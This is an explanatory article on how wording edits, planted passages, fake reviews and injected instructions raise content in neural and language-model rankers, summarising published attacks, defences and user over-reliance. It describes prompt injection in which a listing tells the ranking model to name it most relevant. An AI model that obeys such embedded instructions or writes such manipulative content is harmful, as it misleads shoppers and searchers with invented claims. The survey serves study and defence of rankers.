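# How content is optimised to manipulate neural search rankings, and why users accept the results after earlier good experience

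## How neural rankers order results, and what it means to trust them

A neural ranker is a neural network that scores how well each candidate text answers a query, so that a search service can put the candidates in order. Web search engines, online shops and AI assistants use these rankers to decide which pages, products and sources people see first. A high place brings readers and money, so some people write or alter content to rank higher than its relevance or quality warrants. This practice, called rank manipulation, is rarely visible to the people reading the results. They judge a result partly by its content and partly by their past experience with the service, so after years of good answers they have little reason to check the next one.

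Computer scientists have mostly studied the manipulation of rankings, while psychologists have mostly studied users' trust in the results. Both subjects are relevant when someone acts on a manipulated result without looking any further.

### One query, from index to answer

When someone searches for "best carbon monoxide alarm for a boat", the search service looks in its index, a processed copy of the pages it has collected. Running a large neural network over billions of pages for every query would take too much computation, so the service works in stages. A retriever quickly fetches plausible candidates, then a slower, more accurate reranker reorders the short list. At Google, the stages narrow tens of thousands of candidates to several hundred, and then to the ten or so links on the first page.

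A reranker can only order the pages that the retriever finds, so a manipulator must get a page past the retriever before text aimed at the reranker can have any effect. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) notes that researchers normally observe a reranker only after the retriever has selected its candidates, which makes it hard to tell which stage determined a page's position.

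AI search adds a stage after retrieval, in which a language model (a network that produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini) writes one answer from the retrieved web pages, usually with citations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) used the companies' own testimony to describe this process, known as grounding, in its remedies ruling in the government's antitrust case against Google. The chatbot turns the user's prompt into a search query, sends it to a search engine, and uses the content of the results in its reply. A Microsoft witness told the court that such products treat search results as fact, so bad results lead to bad answers. If a manipulated page about boat alarms ranks among the top few results, its claims can reappear in the answer with only a small link to show their source.

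The model may also run related searches that the user never typed, which Google calls "query fan-out". *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's documentation on AI Overviews (the summaries above its ordinary results) and AI Mode (its conversational search). For an Overview, Google's systems first examine the ranked results for the query and pass snippets to the model. The model may then run the related searches, and the answer links to pages that support it.

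It is less clear how closely the cited pages follow the ordinary ranking. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes the summaries as backed by top web results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries from one US location over 40 days in March and April 2026, and found that 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear in the first-page results for the same query. They infer that Google selects sources with a mechanism distinct from its ranking algorithm. Fan-out could be a simpler explanation, since a page can rank first for a related search and not appear for the original one. Either way, users who check an answer's sources against the first page of results will not find nearly a third of the cited sites there.

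### From matching words to ordering lists

Before neural networks, search engines mostly matched words. BM25, the standard formula, adds up a contribution from each query word t that occurs in a page d:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k + 1) / [f(t, d) + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the page, and IDF(t) is larger for words that few pages contain. The page's length is |d|, the average length is L, and k and b are constants that engineers tune. The fraction levels off as the count grows, so the tenth occurrence of "alarm" adds far less to the score than the first. A page that says "CO detector" and "yacht" instead of the query's words scores close to zero for the boat query, however good its advice.

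A dense retriever gets round this by turning the query and the page, separately, into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The score is their dot product:

score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Suppose the boat query becomes (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). A page on CO detectors for yachts at (0.7, 0.6, 0.0) scores 0.86, and a page on boat paint at (0.1, 0.7, 0.6) scores 0.49. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and nobody assigns each number a meaning. Training adjusts the network until queries and the pages that suited them give large products. The method is fast because a page's vector does not depend on the query, so the service can compute it in advance.

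RankEmbed, one of Google's main learned signals, has this design, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of call notes that became a court exhibit. The notes describe it as strong on common queries but potentially poor on rare ones. Yet the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites Nayak's testimony that it helped particularly with rare queries. Both can be true if results for rare queries were even worse before RankEmbed.

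A reranker processes the query and the page together. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement with BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018. The engineer joins query and page into one input, and the network produces a single relevance score between 0 and 1. Its layers can relate "boat" in the query to "not suitable for marine use" in the page, a detail that a dense retriever may well lose when it compresses the whole page into one vector. The network has to run again for every pair of query and page, so this method comes after retrieval. ColBERT, another model in the same comparison, encodes query and page separately, like a dense retriever, but keeps finer-grained vectors and compares those at the end. BERT also has a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Engineers commonly cut longer pages off there, as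 *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) notes, so a long page's score may depend only on its opening.

The newest rerankers are general language models. An engineer can have the model grade each candidate alone, or give it the query and a whole list of candidates and ask it to rank them. When the model ranks a whole list, a page's position also depends on the text of the competing pages. With either method, the candidates' text sits in the same input as the engineer's instructions, so a page's author writes part of what the model responds to. It is also hard to say what rule such a model follows. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* held the candidates fixed and found that no single interpretable policy accounted for the orderings.

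### Where services run them in 2026

A Google guide that predates the company's November 2026 documentation lists several neural systems in its search ranking: BERT, RankBrain, passage ranking (which scores individual sections of a page) and neural matching (which matches concepts in queries to concepts in pages). The November documentation, quoted by Schwartz, ties the generative features directly to those core ranking systems. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that in the same month Google made that model the default in AI Mode for all users and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions. Google said in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview on 13.7% of their queries overall, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

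Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, a quicker search technology that uses RankEmbed signals and retrieves fewer documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that FastSearch's results are lower in quality than Google's fully ranked results. According to testimony in the same ruling, Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on Bing's ranking to order its citations.

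Smaller services have also used language models for ranking. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports that a language-model reranker raised the click rate by 5.3% compared with the retriever's own order, in a randomised live trial of more than 200,000 recommendations in April and May 2026. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a system in which a language model wrote relevance labels in advance and a smaller ranker learned from them, so no language model had to run while shoppers waited.

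Large search services do not disclose how much weight a neural score carries in the final order. Google uses more than 100 raw signals, including links, page quality and past clicks, so a laboratory experiment that fools one BERT reranker has fooled only one component of such a system.

### Why a learned score is open to exploitation

A search service wants to rank pages by usefulness, but it cannot measure usefulness directly for every query and page. Instead, it trains a neural network on data it can record, which for RankEmbed were scores from human raters and a portion of 70 days of search logs. The service then ranks pages by the network's score, which tracks usefulness fairly well on pages like those in the training data.

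Problems start when a page's author knows this, because the author controls one of the two inputs. An honest author can raise the score by making the page more useful, but changes that don't help readers, or that leave them worse off, can raise it too. Once authors choose text for its score, the top pages are no longer a fair sample of the pages on which score and usefulness went together.

Search manipulation predates neural networks. According to the notes in the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, one Google signal measured quality partly by how many other pages linked to a page. Advertisers responded by building large sites of useless content to get into the results, and Google's engineers had to develop new signals. According to the same notes, clicks are also easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for user experience. One early signal compared how often people saw a link with how often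 they clicked it, and it favoured links that already ranked high, because people tend to click the top results.

Neural rankers are not always worse than older ones in this respect. In 2021, before services used large language models as rerankers, Wu and colleagues compared neural models with BM25 and other earlier methods on five kinds of robustness, including robustness to altered queries and manipulated documents. The neural models did worse in most cases, though some came out best on two of the five. Manipulation can be harder to spot with neural rankers, however. Anyone who reads a page stuffed with the word "alarm" will notice, but the wording that changes a neural score need not stand out, and often nobody can say why it works.

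### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to each small change in the input. The attacker can then choose words accordingly, as Wang and colleagues did against BERT. Few outsiders have this access to a live service's ranker, but they do have it to published models, and the service may have built its ranker on one.

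A black-box attacker sees only the search system's outputs, such as the order of results or, in AI search, the answer and its citations. They can change a page, wait, and check the results again, but this is slow and noisy. They can also collect queries and their results, train a surrogate model to imitate the target, and test changes on the surrogate first.

The Google case included a dispute over how much data an imitation takes. Nayak said that even hundreds of query-and-result pairs would be enough to approximate certain Google signals. Google was resisting an order to share data with rivals at the time, and the court called its worry about mimicry overstated. But the court was considering rival search engines, and a manipulator needs much less than a rival does. Even a surrogate that is a poor search engine can be good enough for manipulation if it usually predicts whether an edit will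 move a page up or down in the target's ranking.

### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

In everyday speech, "trust" covers several distinct things. In the strict sense, trust is a person's belief that a system will give good results. Reliance is acting on a result, whatever the person believes about it. Scrutiny is observable checking, such as opening the sources, looking at lower results or comparing with another source. A boat owner with five minutes before the shop shuts may buy the top-ranked alarm while doubting the ranking. A marine surveyor may think highly of the search engine and still look up the safety standard because the job requires it. Researchers therefore cannot infer whether people checked from a questionnaire about trust, or what they believed from a log of clicks.

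Fewer clicks do not necessarily mean that users scrutinise results less. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, with no gain in reported satisfaction. Some of that drop may reflect less scrutiny, but many of the lost clicks were from people who clicked only to get an answer, which the summary now supplies, and not to check anything.

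Learned trust comes from a person's own experience of a system's past results. Trust can also come from perceived competence, an impression created by fluency, confidence or reputation, which requires no experience of the system. That impression can be wrong. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The sources conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. The other 7.0% did not appear in the source text that the researchers' software could retrieve, so some of these may be retrieval failures. Source quality and claim accuracy were largely independent, so a citation to a respected site is weak evidence that the site supports the claim.

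Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. The boat owner who never opens a second page is complacent if the ranking fails often enough to make checking worthwhile. Automation bias means giving an automated suggestion more weight than it deserves given the other evidence. An owner who reads an independent test that the top-ranked alarm failed, but buys it anyway because it ranked first, shows automation bias despite having checked.

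High trust is no error in itself. Somebody who expects good results 99 times in 100 from a system that delivers them 99 times in 100 has it right, and skipping a check can be sensible too. A check pays when

p × c × L > cost of checking

where p is the chance that the result is bad, c the chance that the check would reveal it, and L the loss from acting on it. With p at 1%, c at 50% and a wasted £40 at stake, a check is worth 20 pence, and few people would spend five minutes on it. If the alarm has to wake a sleeping family, the same sum comes out very differently at exactly the same level of trust. Designers call the target "appropriate reliance", a term that Microsoft's *Google Search*, a design example on disclaimers in AI search, sets against "overreliance". Microsoft adds that measures against overreliance can backfire. It is easy to see one way: a warning that makes people rely less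 on everything also makes them rely less on the good results.

Manipulation makes this calculation unreliable because p is not the same for every query. A person might have made 1,000 searches. On 980 of them, nobody had any reason to interfere, and 1% of the results were bad. On the other 20, sellers were competing for the top place, and 20% were bad. About 14 results were bad in total, so the person's experience supports the belief that the service is right more than 98% of the time. That belief is correct on average, but the service is right only 80% of the time on contested searches, including the one for the boat alarm.

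The invented figures also assume that people notice bad results. In practice, searchers seldom learn afterwards whether a result was correct, so an unreliable ranker can look the same to them as a reliable one.

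## Small wording changes that lift a page in a neural ranker

The owner of a boat-alarm page that ranks 60th can make the page more useful, or can look for wording that the ranker happens to score more highly. Since 2022, computer scientists have run experiments to find how small a wording change can raise a page's rank. On public test collections, one added sentence usually moves a page from the second half of the top 100 into the top ten, and a single word often raises it a few places. There is much less evidence about live search engines.

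### What the attacker is trying to do

The attacker starts with a query q and a page d, to which the ranker gives a score s(q, d). The task is to choose a change p, which may swap words or add them, so as to

maximise s(q, d + p) subject to Sim(d, d + p) ≥ ε

Sim measures how close the two versions are in meaning, and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Researchers usually use cosine similarity for Sim. A network turns each version into a vector, and cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so 1 means they point the same way. The edited page should also read fluently, because an edit is of little use if readers or spam filters notice it.

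Suppose a ranker uses two-number vectors and dot-product scores. The query is (0.8, 0.6) and the page is (0.5, 0.5), so the page scores 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, behind rivals at 0.74 and 0.72. An edit changes the page's vector to (0.54, 0.53). The page now scores 0.432 + 0.318 = 0.75 and ranks first, although the cosine similarity between its old and new vectors is above 0.999.

The edit added (0.04, 0.03), which is 0.05 times the query vector, to the page's vector. A dot-product score rises fastest in that direction. The edit lengthened the page's vector but barely turned it, so the change stayed within the similarity limit. If the ranker had scored pages by cosine similarity, the page's score would have risen only from 0.990 to 0.991.

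### Finding the words that matter

Real attackers can't type in a vector. They have to find words that move it, and gradients make the search much cheaper. If xᵢ is the vector of the word now at position i, v the vector of a possible replacement, and gᵢ the gradient of the score at that position, then

change in score ≈ (v − xᵢ) · gᵢ

One forward and backward pass through the network gives gᵢ, which attackers use to estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary with simple arithmetic. The estimate is rough, so they run the ranker itself on the most promising candidates. The size of gᵢ also shows which of the page's existing words most influence its score.

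Wang and colleagues used this method in 2022 with full access to a BERT ranker. Three well-chosen words at the start of a short passage lifted it, on average, from below rank 50 into the top three. On longer web pages, five words moved a page by around 80 places and a single word by 46. The start of the page was the most sensitive position. About half of the promoting words came from the query, but words about natural disasters also often appeared for unrelated queries, and the researchers could not explain why.

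For a black-box attack, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, took the gradients from a surrogate model instead. They sent queries to the target, a BERT ranker, and labelled the first result for each query as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. They then trained a second BERT on those labels. A rank is a poor thing to optimise directly, because most small edits leave it unchanged and give no hint of the right direction. PRADA therefore minimises a loss built from the surrogate's scores:

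loss = Σ max(0, β − s(q, d + p) + s(q, d′))

The sum runs over the rival pages d′, and each rival adds to the loss until the edited page leads it by β. In the toy example, where β is 0.01, the two rivals add 0.05 and 0.03 before the edit and nothing after it. PRADA picks the words with the largest gradients, looks for synonyms that reduce the loss, and tries them on the target one at a time, keeping a swap only if the page's rank improves.

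PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of the web documents it attacked by changing 4% of their words. Human judges thought 85% of the edited documents were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals. Repeating query words in the documents instead, an old spam technique, succeeded nearly as often, at 93.1%, but the judges thought only 6% of those documents were unaltered.

The gradients contributed less to this than one would expect from the design. When Wu and colleagues chose the words at random and kept the other steps, success fell only to 86.1%. When they chose synonyms using random directions instead of the surrogate's gradients, success was still 94.7%. Much of the gain evidently came from repeated trials on the target, which are quick in a laboratory but slow on the web.

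### From swapped words to added sentences

"Success" in these figures means any rise in rank, even from 60th to 59th. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) also counted how many passages reached the top ten, where searchers might see them. They took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million short web passages, and attacked passages ranked between 51st and 100th. PRADA raised 77.9% of these passages but brought only 3.5% into the top ten.

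The IDEM method leaves the original text unchanged and adds one sentence of up to 12 words. A language model writes several hundred candidate sentences that connect the query to the page. A surrogate ranker then helps choose a sentence and where to put it, balancing the page's score against how naturally the sentence fits the text around it. Because the surrogate isn't used to write the sentences, a poor one weakens the attack less.

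*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) creates a new sentence for the page by editing vectors. It takes the vector of an existing sentence and moves it in small steps towards the vector of an anchor text, such as the query or the current top result. A limit on the total movement keeps the new vector close to the original meaning. A second model turns that vector into a sentence, which the attacker inserts where it scores best.

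The table compares the methods on the same test. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so fluent writing has low perplexity. The unaltered passages averaged 37.3. The close surrogate learned from the target's results for 6,837 queries, and the weak surrogate from results for 200.

| Method | Change to the passage | In top ten, close surrogate | In top ten, weak surrogate | Perplexity, close surrogate |
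|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Up to 20 words swapped | 3.5% | 1.4% | 94.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | Up to 12 tokens added at the start | 81.3% | 33.2% | 107.9 |
| IDEM | One sentence added | 87.4% | 74.8% | 36.4 |
| EMPRA | One sentence added | 95.6% | 83.1% | 34.4 |
| Query copied to the start | The query itself added | 86.9% (no surrogate) | 86.9% (no surrogate) | 45.4 |

The weak surrogate copied the target poorly. Only 41% of its top ten results matched the target's, yet EMPRA used it to bring five in six passages into the top ten. A few hundred queries can therefore be enough for manipulation. EMPRA also worked with generic ranking models trained without any data from the target, putting between 74% and 85% of passages in the top ten.

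The last row shows that copying the query to the top of the page, which takes no skill, worked about as well as IDEM and better than the other two older methods. The main advantage of the elaborate methods is that their changes are harder to spot. Bigdeli and colleagues point out that a search engine could filter out pages that contain the exact query, but this would also remove many legitimate pages that use a common question as a heading.

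Text written to manipulate one ranker often works on others. EMPRA's edited passages, prepared against one reranker, reached the top ten of two others about 90% of the time. However, all three were trained on MS MARCO, so they may share weaknesses that a ranker with different training data would lack. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) train a language model on examples of edits that did and did not raise a page's rank. The trained model writes the added text in one pass, without querying the target again, and the results carry over to rerankers, vector-based rankers and rankers built on large language models.

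A page can keep a high similarity score even when its claims have changed. In one EMPRA example, the query was whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins. The original passage ranked 91st and included advice to tell a health care provider about any supplements. Adding a sentence stating that anyone can take a prenatal vitamin during pregnancy, a claim missing from the original, moved the passage to first place. A ranker that ranks direct answers higher will also rank invented ones higher, unless another part of the system checks them.

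Counting the places a page gains also leaves out which pages it displaced. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures harm more directly, using as its main metric the average number of helpful documents that each harmful one outranks.

### A single word

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, reduce the edit to one word. They average the vectors of the query's words and take the vocabulary word closest to that average, which they call the query centre. They try three ways of using it. The first puts the word at the start of the passage, and the second substitutes it for the most similar word already there. Neither needs access to the ranker. The third uses the ranker's gradients to find 20 influential positions, tries the word at each, and keeps the best.

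The tests used MS MARCO passages with 43 queries from TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 54 from TREC Deep Learning 2020, both public benchmarks. BM25 fetched 100 passages for each query, and a neural model, either a BERT reranker or monoT5, ranked them. With BERT, the gradient-guided version raised the passage's rank in 91.0% of cases on the 2019 queries and 87.1% on the 2020 queries. With monoT5, it did so in 65.2% and 59.5% of cases. Putting the word at the start succeeded in 44% to 57% of cases, and substitution in 31% to 54%. The similarity between the original and edited passages was 0.96 to 0.98 throughout.

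These figures count rises of any size, and the average rise was modest. Against BERT, the gradient-guided word gained 13 places on the 2019 queries and 9 on the 2020 queries. PRADA, which the researchers also gave full access to the ranker, gained 18 and 20 places, but it changed 12% to 14% of the words and similarity fell to about 0.86. The 91% figure therefore applies to an attacker who has the model's weights and counts any improvement as success. An outsider using one word can expect to succeed about half the time, and will seldom move a page from far down the list to the first page of results.

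Passages between about rank 40 and rank 80 were the most vulnerable. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that top passages already have nearly the highest score they can get, while those at the bottom are too far from the query's subject for one word to help. PRADA's results show a similar pattern, with the lowest success rates at ranks 11 to 20 (84.5%) and 91 to 100 (87.5%). Differences in how closely scores are spaced may also contribute, since a small gain passes more rivals where scores are close together. A searcher wouldn't notice a move from 60th to 47th place, but it can matter in a staged system if the next stage accepts only 50 candidates.

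### Adding passages to the collection

All these attacks raise an existing page's rank for a chosen query. In corpus poisoning, the attacker instead adds new passages to the collection, designed so that a dense retriever will fetch them for many queries, including ones the attacker has never seen. The attacker does not change the retriever. This is a realistic threat wherever strangers can post, as on Reddit or Wikipedia.

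Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, grouped training queries with similar vectors and wrote one 50-token passage for each group. They started with an ordinary passage and used gradients over 5,000 steps to replace its tokens and raise its average dot product with the group's queries. An attack succeeded on a new query if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20.

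Planted passages worked much better against some retrievers than others. With Contriever, which was trained without labelled examples, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84% of test queries. With DPR, which was trained on labelled questions and answers, one passage reached no queries and 50 passages reached 19%. Reaching at least half the queries on every retriever in the comparison took 500 passages, less than 0.02% of a collection of 2.7 million. On Contriever, passages written for general-knowledge questions also worked for 94% of questions in a financial collection. Ten passages that each opened with a fixed piece of misinformation still reached 60% of queries.

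The same passages affected fewer than 0.5% of queries on a closely related retriever, and none on an unrelated one or on BM25. This does not prove that an unknown retriever is safe. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) warns that a weak surrogate can make a target look much harder to attack than it is, and *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a newer attack that does transfer between models.

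### What the defences miss

A fluency filter rejects text that a language model predicts badly. It works well on passages built token by token. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, could separate their passages of this kind from real ones almost perfectly. The filter fails when a language model writes the added sentences. Passages edited with IDEM and EMPRA had slightly lower perplexity than the originals, so a filter strict enough to catch them would reject ordinary pages first. Older spam detectors have a similar weakness. At its strictest setting, the one Wu and colleagues tested caught 99% of pages stuffed with query words but only 19% of pages edited with PRADA.

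Bigdeli and colleagues tried to detect manipulated passages with a neural network trained to judge whether English is grammatical and natural. It flagged 94% of the passages edited with Wang and colleagues' method but only 28% of those from EMPRA, and it also flagged 22% of the unaltered passages. The sample was 32 passages per method, so the last two figures differ by about two passages. If those two rates held on a web where one page in 100 was manipulated with EMPRA, only about one in 80 flagged pages would actually be manipulated. A detector trained on actual attacks might do better. Human reviewers didn't help either, as two annotators judged 59% of the EMPRA passages to be normal and only 50% of the originals.

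In adversarial training, engineers generate manipulated texts, add them to the training data, and train the ranker to give them low scores. The evidence for this method is thin so far. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* reports preliminary results in which it reduced the success of attacks without harming ordinary retrieval. The training covers only the kinds of manipulation that the engineers thought to generate, so attackers can look for others.

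Other defences change how the system computes the score. Zhong and colleagues capped the length of passage vectors because their planted passages, like the edited page in the toy example, had unusually long ones. The attack's success on Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary queries with a correct passage in the top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. In the toy example, capping every vector at the original page's length would cut the edited page's score from 0.75 to 0.701, barely above the original 0.70. The cap doesn't stop an edit that turns the vector towards the query without lengthening it, and Zhong and colleagues expect attacks on narrower groups of queries to be harder to catch this way.

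*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes a defence that splits each document into fragments and combines their vectors, so that one poisoned fragment has limited influence. The version with the strongest guarantee can make retrieval much less useful. Attackers can also adapt to defences they know about, and *ProGRank* (2026) cites benchmarks in which adaptive attacks weakened many existing defences.

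### From test collections to a live engine

In most of these reranking tests, the researchers took a list that BM25 had already fetched, replaced one passage with its edited version, and ran the reranker again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited page would first have to get through retrieval. The competing passages also stayed the same, whereas competitors on a contested commercial query may be editing their own pages. The passages were short, averaging 58 words, so a 12-word sentence made up a large part of the text. Chen and colleagues left longer documents for later work, but length is not a reliable protection. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one word at the start moved long web pages by 46 places.

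Systems that supply web pages to a language model often cut them into chunks and rerank the chunks, which can break an attack by accident. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a poisoned document's retrieval score survived in its best chunk. At the smallest chunk size, three earlier attacks typically kept about a third of the score, and rerankers reliably promoted chunks only when about 70% survived. The researchers then designed an attack that accounted for many possible chunk boundaries and for the kind of text the reranker ranks highly, and it kept about 80%. Their main test assumed that the attacker had models of the same family as the target's. Even so, the failure of older attacks on a realistic system is weak evidence that the system is secure.

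None of these experiments include links, clicks or site reputation. How much protection these signals give depends on their weights, which are undisclosed. Suppose an engine averages the text score with a reputation score. The edited page in the toy example has 0.75 for text and 0.60 for reputation, so it averages 0.675. If both rivals have a reputation of 0.70, they average 0.72 and 0.71, and the edit gains nothing. If all three sites have the same reputation, the edited page still ranks first. Wording should therefore matter most where the other signals are weak or equal, as they may be for a rare query or a new product. An attacker can also benefit from a well-known site's reputation by posting there. Click data might eventually expose a useless page, but users tend to click high-ranking links, which could help the page at first.

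Wu and colleagues left a test on a real search engine to future work. The laboratory results establish that neural rerankers have this weakness, but they don't measure how often it determines a page's place on Google's first page. Field tests on live AI search services give more direct evidence. The laboratory setup more closely resembles a smaller service that relies heavily on one neural model, such as an online shop where sellers write their own listings. Researchers have also attacked language models that rank products.

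## Product descriptions that steer a language model's recommendations

When a shopper asks an AI assistant which camera to buy, the assistant may fetch ten sellers' listings and have a language model rank them. The seller in tenth place can add text to their own listing, but can't change the model or the rival listings. Adding text to improve a listing's rank is a form of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and placing content so that AI search cites or recommends it. In one large experiment, added text moved most products from last place to first. The gains are much smaller in tests that give the seller fewer advantages.

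### From tenth place to first

Jin, Zeng and colleagues tested a method called CORE in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (first released in February 2026). They ran an Amazon search for each of 200 products in 15 categories, saved the text of the top ten listings, and gave it to a language model to rank. They always tried to promote the tenth product by adding text. Without added text, the models largely kept Amazon's order, and the tenth product never reached the top five.

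The researchers then tried adding three kinds of text: an optimised string of tokens with no readable meaning, a passage of step-by-step reasoning that compares the options and settles on the target product, and a customer review that makes the case for that product through a personal story.

They found the strings by making 2,000 rounds of small changes to them, using Llama-3.1-8B as a surrogate model. For the reasoning and the reviews, a language model wrote a draft, and the software added it to the listing and prompted the target model for a new ranking. The draft was then revised repeatedly until the ranking was close enough to the desired one or the attempts ran out.

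With the best-performing kind of text, the product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. These are averages over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, and all four developers have since released newer models. The table compares the three kinds of text on GPT-4o. The ranking figures are for home and kitchen products, and the human judgements come from a separate test with 20 people.

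| Added text | Ranked first | Perplexity | Samples people judged manipulated | Ranked first despite a perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31 | 12% | – |
| String | 33% | 1,527 | 98.5% | 0% |
| Reasoning | 81% | 72 | 62% | 3.5% |
| Review | 79% | 32 | 18% | 72.5% |

The reviews are the hardest to defend against, because they work about as well as the reasoning and read almost like ordinary listings. The people in the test knew to look for manipulation, so shoppers would probably notice even less. One air fryer review, made up entirely by a language model, described six months of testing and criticised several named rivals.

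Jin and colleagues describe the effect of a listing's starting position with a simple model:

log P(first) = f − λk + c

Here k is the listing's place in the search results, f measures how well its text suits the query in the language model's calculation, λ is the penalty for each place further down, and c is a constant. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first and tenth listings have the same f. The tenth is nine places lower, so its log probability is 4.5 lower and its chance of coming first is about 90 times smaller. The added text has to raise f enough to make up the difference.

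A listing's starting position matters again when its rivals use the same methods. In another test, the researchers added a string to one of the top three listings, reasoning to another and a review to the third, and tried all six orders. In five orders, the model most often ranked first whichever of the reasoning and review listings appeared earlier. If every seller in a shop used CORE, the shop might therefore end up with much longer listings in close to their original order.

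The experiment also favoured the attacker because the software refined the reasoning and the reviews, though not the strings, against the same model and ten listings used to measure success. A real shop's results change as sellers come and go. The models also received saved listings, not results from a live shopping service with its own spam controls.

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran CORE's published optimisation procedure on Amazon products and web passages, using GPT-4o-mini and up to five rounds of revision. The target reached the top three in 57% of cases, up from 17% without the attack. Review-style text put it first in 56% of cases and reasoning-style text in 33%. These effects are large but well below those reported in CORE. The two papers share three authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

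### What a language model responds to

A language model ranks products by writing a list one token at a time. The probability of each token depends on the model's whole input, including all ten descriptions. A seller who wants their product listed first can use any text that makes this more likely, even if it contains nothing useful to the shopper. Odd token sequences, instructions and sales arguments can all work, for different reasons.

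**Token sequences found by search.** These exploit the model's arithmetic directly. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, add up to 30 tokens to a description, choosing each in two stages. The first stage uses gradients, as in the word-level attacks on neural rankers, to shortlist 512 candidate tokens. The second stage runs the model on each candidate and calculates

loss = w₁ × ranking loss + w₂ × readability loss

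The ranking loss is low when the model is likely to begin its list with the product's name, and the readability loss is low when the token follows naturally from the text before it. The software then picks a token at random, giving much higher odds to those with a low combined loss.

The readability weight changes from token to token:

w₂ = β × (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. After "stainless", the model is nearly certain that "steel" comes next, so H is close to zero, the readability weight w₂ is close to its maximum of β, and the method will probably accept "steel". After "this camera is", many words would fit, so w₂ falls and the ranking loss has more influence on the choice.

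With ten products in random order and no edits, a product's average rank is 5.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, the added tokens improved the average to 4.43 for books, 3.37 for cameras and 3.26 for coffee machines. When Xing and colleagues gave the camera text to GPT-5.1, a much larger model, the average was 5.76, so there was no sign of promotion. They also found that texts for different products could converge on the same stock phrases, such as "stainless steel body", which a shop could detect by comparing listings. Neither loss measures whether the text is true, and the text for one book included a claim that it had won a Pulitzer Prize.

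In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model is only supposed to evaluate. This can work because the model receives that content in the same input as its legitimate instructions, and nothing in the input reliably marks whose instructions it should follow.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of injected instruction. One tells the model to name the attacker's document as the most relevant, and the other redefines relevance so that this document qualifies. The researchers showed each model two or four documents at a time, inserted an instruction into one the model had not preferred, and counted how often the model then put that document first. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, probably because they are better at following instructions, including ones they should ignore.

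Flan-T5, which has an older encoder-decoder design with separate parts for processing the input and producing the output, resisted these instructions well. But this design doesn't always protect a model. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which injected prompts inflated the scores of monoT5, a reranker with the same design.

Yin and colleagues also found that attacks with a high success rate didn't always severely reduce ranking quality. For example, an instruction that makes the model prefer one irrelevant document to another counts as a successful attack, even though the results are no worse for the searcher.

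Product descriptions can also sway a language model's recommendations without a hidden command, by using statistics, quotations and claims of authority. These probably work partly because models learn from human writing, where recommendations often come with such evidence. A model given only the listings also cannot check a figure, so an invented one can influence the model as much as a real one.

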